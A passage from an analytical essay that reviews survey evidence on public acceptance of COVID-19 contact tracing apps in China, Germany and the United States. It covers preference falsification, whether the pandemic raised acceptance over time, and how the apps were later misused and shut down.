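None of the list experiments in the table found that much. Robinson and Tannenberg's result would suggest taking 25 points off Chinese acceptance, which leaves about 56 percent, still 15 points above Germany. Using the highest share in the table, 38 percent, leaves about 50 percent. Falsification on the scale found so far could thus account for much of the gap, perhaps most of it, but not all. List experiments may miss some hidden opposition, however, so the true level of falsification could be higher.

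The experiments also measured support for leaders, officials and a constitutional change, not for an app. A question about an app may be less sensitive. Chinese respondents did criticise other forms of surveillance. In Chen and Zhan's study, support for monitoring what people do on their phones averaged about 2.2 out of 4, which is on the side of opposition. In Kostka's 2019 survey, 9 percent of Chinese respondents opposed facial recognition and another 25 percent were neutral. A year later, 2 percent opposed contact tracing apps and 17 percent were neutral. These answers suggest that respondents did not feel they had to approve of every technology the state uses.

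On the other hand, the Health Code was a government policy during an emergency, and the term-limit result shows that a specific policy can be more sensitive than general trust. The most direct check would be a list experiment with the Health Code as the added item. If answers had a standard deviation of about one item, splitting the 2,201 Chinese respondents into two equal groups would have given a margin of error of about 8 points, small enough to detect a fall of 40 points.

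## Whether the crisis made people more accepting

The title of the main article, *In times of crisis*, suggests that people accept in an emergency what they would otherwise refuse. If so, a government could introduce surveillance during an epidemic and keep it afterwards. The June 2020 survey alone cannot test this idea. All 6,464 people answered during the pandemic, and there are no answers from before it to compare theirs with because COVID-19 apps did not yet exist.

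A single survey can compare people who see the crisis as serious with people who don't, but this doesn't test whether the crisis made people more accepting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pandemic raised acceptance of contact tracing apps in Germany from 30 to 41 percent among both worried and unworried people. The survey would find no link between worry and acceptance, despite the 11-point rise. Even if it did find a link, the crisis might not be the cause, since anxious people may be more willing to accept such apps in any year.

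### Fear of the virus and willingness to share data

Habich-Sobiegalla and Kostka (2022) made this comparison with the same respondents in *Sharing is caring*. They asked what personal data people would share through the apps and found that perceptions of the crisis seemed to have only limited influence on the answers.

Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla drew on two theories. In the trade-off model, privacy and security compete, so people give up more privacy the more threatened they feel. Kostka cites Davis and Silver, who found that Americans traded civil liberties for safety, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The privacy calculus is broader because people can weigh the risk against any benefit, including convenience.

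The trade-off model and the privacy calculus overlap, because fear of illness can raise the expected benefit of an app. *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan* suggests that how people weigh benefits against risks may depend on how likely and how severe they think an infection would be. If someone is terrified of the virus but thinks the app is useless, the trade-off model suggests that they will lean towards sharing, while the privacy calculus suggests that they will refuse. A weak link between crisis perceptions and sharing therefore counts mainly against the trade-off model.

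Habich-Sobiegalla and Kostka found that the privacy calculus could explain people's willingness to share sensitive data but not less sensitive data. This is probably because less sensitive data carries little risk for anyone, so people have little to weigh. Habit or a general attitude to the authorities may then determine whether they share it.

People seem to have treated sharing sensitive health information as part of accepting an app. *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* (Cascini, Pantovic and colleagues, 2024), a review that includes the Berlin results, reports that 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 41 percent of both Germans and Americans would share this information through the apps. Each figure is within 2 percentage points of that country's acceptance rate. This makes sense because a tracing app can only warn people if users report their infections.

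A result from the spring of 2020 is harder to explain with the privacy calculus. The Germans whom Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed understood that the most intrusive of three imaginary apps was riskier for their privacy and harder to decline, and they did not expect it to work any better. Yet 55 to 56 percent found it acceptable, compared with 61 to 64 percent for the mildest. If people had carefully weighed the risks and benefits, the difference should have been larger. It almost disappeared when they considered added safeguards, such as deleting all data after six months or letting people opt out.

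Other research also found that fear explained little. In July 2020, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere asked 3,547 American adults about nine scenarios for using digital data in public health. Penn LDI's *U.S. Public Skeptical of Sharing Digital Data for COVID-19 Control* reports that most did not view these uses favourably. Support was associated with political ideology, but not with personal experience of COVID-19 or local case rates. Regional death rates had mattered just as little in Altmann and colleagues' survey.

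At any one time, the people most exposed to the virus were not much more willing to share data than others in their country. Willingness could still have risen over time across whole countries.

### The comparison with facial recognition

Kostka's 2019 survey on facial recognition is the closest her own work comes to a measurement of acceptance before the pandemic. Doubters again include people who gave a neutral answer.

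| Country | Doubters, facial recognition, 2019 | Doubters, tracing apps, 2020 | Opposed, facial recognition, 2019 | Opposed, tracing apps, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34% | 19% | 9% | 2% |
| Germany | 63% | 60% | 32% | 27% |
| United States | 56% | 61% | 26% | 22% |

The share of doubters differed substantially only in China, where it was 15 percentage points lower for tracing apps. It was 3 points lower in Germany and 5 points higher in the United States. Kostka suggests that the pandemic gave the apps a public health justification, and that the health benefits people saw in them had a particularly strong effect on acceptance in China.

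Opposition alone, without the neutral answers, was lower for the apps than for facial recognition in all three countries. Calculated from the numbers of respondents, the difference was about 6 percentage points in China, 5 in Germany and 4 in the United States. The share of Americans who were neutral or opposed rose only because neutral answers rose from 29 to 38 percent, which is unsurprising when most Americans had no app to judge. The relative difference was still largest in China, where opposition was about 70 percent lower for the apps, compared with roughly 15 percent lower in the other two countries.

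These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the crisis. Kostka warns generally about comparing her surveys, and the surveys also asked about different technologies in different years. She notes that collecting biometric data is a more visible intrusion than the data collection behind social credit systems, so people might have preferred a tracing app to a face scanner even without a pandemic.

Kostka's 2018 survey gives another reason for caution. In it, 21 percent of Chinese respondents were doubters about social credit systems, almost the same as the 19 percent for tracing apps in 2020. Doubt about a state technology in China could evidently be low without an epidemic. Facial recognition may have been unusually unpopular, in which case the 15-point difference reflects attitudes to face scans more than the effect of COVID-19.

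### Studies that repeated their questions

A better test is to ask similar people the same questions before and during the crisis. Gerdon and four colleagues could do this because they happened to have run a vignette study in Germany in July 2019. Participants judged short descriptions of situations in which personal data would be used, including to fight an outbreak of an infectious disease. The researchers repeated the study in April 2020, during the first peak of the pandemic.

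Gerdon, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Acceptance of Using Health Data for Private and Public Benefit* that acceptance of using health data against an outbreak rose notably, while acceptance in several other scenarios barely changed. In an earlier version, Gerdon and colleagues report 3,502 respondents.

The other scenarios work as a rough control. If Germans had become more relaxed about data in general, or if the 2020 samples happened to include more trusting people, acceptance should have risen in every scenario. Instead, it rose where the pandemic had made the purpose urgent. This fits the theory of contextual integrity, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, one of the researchers. According to the theory, people judge a flow of data by whether it suits its setting, including the kind of data, who receives it and on what conditions. For example, patients may willingly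 tell a doctor things they would never tell an employer.

This is the best evidence that the crisis did make people more accepting, at least in Germany, but the effect was narrow and may not have lasted. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, calls the increase "potentially temporary" and compares it with American support for surveillance, which rose right after 11 September 2001 and fell back over the following months and years. He ran another experiment in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in December 2022 and May 2023, and found that people accepted the use of health data more than the use of other data. The experiment had no round from before the pandemic, so it cannot show how much of the earlier increase remained.

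Kozyreva and colleagues tracked German attitudes after the first shock of the pandemic by surveying 4,357 people in four separate samples, in late March, mid-April, late August to early September, and early November 2020. In March, 68 percent found it acceptable for the government to have access to people's medical records. The share fell in every round and reached 35 percent in November, although infections were rising and Germany was entering a new lockdown. Acceptance of collecting location data followed the same pattern. With about 1,100 people per round, the 33-point fall is too large to be explained by sampling error.

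People were still worried in November, when 41 percent saw the virus as a very or extremely serious threat to their own health, compared with 35 percent in March. If acceptance depended only on fear, it should have held steady or risen.

Acceptance of some measures did rise and fall with the epidemic. In March, 49 percent accepted the collection of data on people's contacts and interactions. The figure fell for two rounds, then rose back to 45 percent in November. The hypothesis therefore fits contact data, which tracing apps need, better than it fits medical records. Kozyreva and colleagues suggest that people came to distinguish between measures that suited the problem and measures they had accepted only at first. Gerdon and colleagues found something similar, though neither study can show how individuals changed their minds, since Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed new people each time.

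In June, after the spring peak, 41 percent of Germans accepted the apps. Some of them may still have done so because of the crisis, but fewer than a survey in March would have found.

The Bochum team's follow-up, *52 Weeks Later*, covers a longer period. It surveyed about 1,000 people in Germany and 1,000 in the United States in each of three rounds between June 2020 and May 2021. Respondents rated the same kinds of hypothetical apps as in the team's first survey, and willingness to use them fell slightly for most purposes. People were less accepting of apps that collected data that could identify the user, and this objection persisted through the year. Ratings of the apps' usefulness were slightly higher than ratings of willingness to use them. Because the first round took place in the summer of 2020, the study missed the sharp fall that spring.

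Not every study found a decline. In *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy*, Simko, Chang and colleagues (2020) surveyed people from several countries weekly from 1 April 2020, then every two weeks until November, and found that privacy preferences stayed roughly stable. But most rounds had only 100 participants, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the surveys could easily have missed a moderate change. The analysis also left out people who already had an app. As less privacy-conscious people install one and drop out of the comparison, those who remain can look more worried about privacy even if nobody has changed their mind. According to *52 Weeks Later*, a later article from the same project found that willingness to adopt the apps rose continuously between April and December 2020.

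Acceptance declined most clearly in Germany, and more clearly for intrusive government powers than for tracing apps. There is no comparable evidence for China, because the Bochum team surveyed the country only in its first round and Kostka's three surveys each asked about a different technology. Yu writes that most Chinese people seem to have accepted the Health Code as a "state of exception", which fits the hypothesis that the crisis made people more accepting. This interpretation is reasonable, but nobody measured what the same people would have accepted in 2019.

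### What happened to the apps

If Chinese users saw the code as an exception, we would expect them to object to attempts to extend it. Some did as early as May 2020, a month before the survey, when Hangzhou's health commission proposed making its code permanent and adding a personal health score. Exercise and sleep would have affected the score, and drinking 200 millilitres of alcohol would have lowered it by 1.5 points. Many people protested on social media that the plan violated their privacy and could lead to discrimination.

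In September the city of Suzhou promoted a "civility code" that would have rated residents' behaviour, but had to drop it within days. Kostka suggests that strict surveillance during the pandemic may have made people more aware of its risks and so contributed to criticism of the code. If she is right, the crisis made people more accepting of contact tracing apps but also warier of later surveillance tools.

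Still, the objections came from people who chose to speak up, so their number is weak evidence of what the majority thought. Yu cites survey research in which Chinese people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of using the Health Code after the pandemic. Their acceptance, at least, did not depend entirely on the emergency.

The most notorious misuse came in June 2022. Customers of several rural banks in Henan province had lost access to their savings and planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Their health codes turned red, although they had no infection or known contact, and they could not travel freely. The incident affected 1,317 people. The Communist Party itself treated it as an abuse and punished several local officials. Respondents in June 2020 could not have known about this case, and the survey had not listed such a use among the apps' possible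 consequences.

China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, after people in many cities protested against lockdowns. On 7 December the central government told most public places to stop checking health codes, with exceptions including hospitals, schools and care homes. A few days later it shut down the separate travel card, which had used phone location records to show where people had been.

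Cities dealt with their local codes in different ways. Officials in Wuxi announced in March 2023 that they had destroyed a billion pieces of personal data collected during the pandemic. Shanghai ended the checks but kept its code as a general pass for city services, including public transport and hospital visits.

Germany's Corona-Warn-App ended more simply. It stopped issuing warnings at the end of April 2023, and the government put it into "sleep mode" on 1 June. The contact records had stayed on users' phones, so there was no central file to delete or reuse.

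Whether these events changed Chinese opinion remains unclear. Chen and Zhan ran their experiment only a few months after the controls ended, but they had no earlier round with the same questions for comparison. No survey published since seems to settle the matter. Repeating the June 2020 question now would give only a partial answer, because respondents would be judging a code they remember, along with its lockdowns, rather than one they need to enter a shop.
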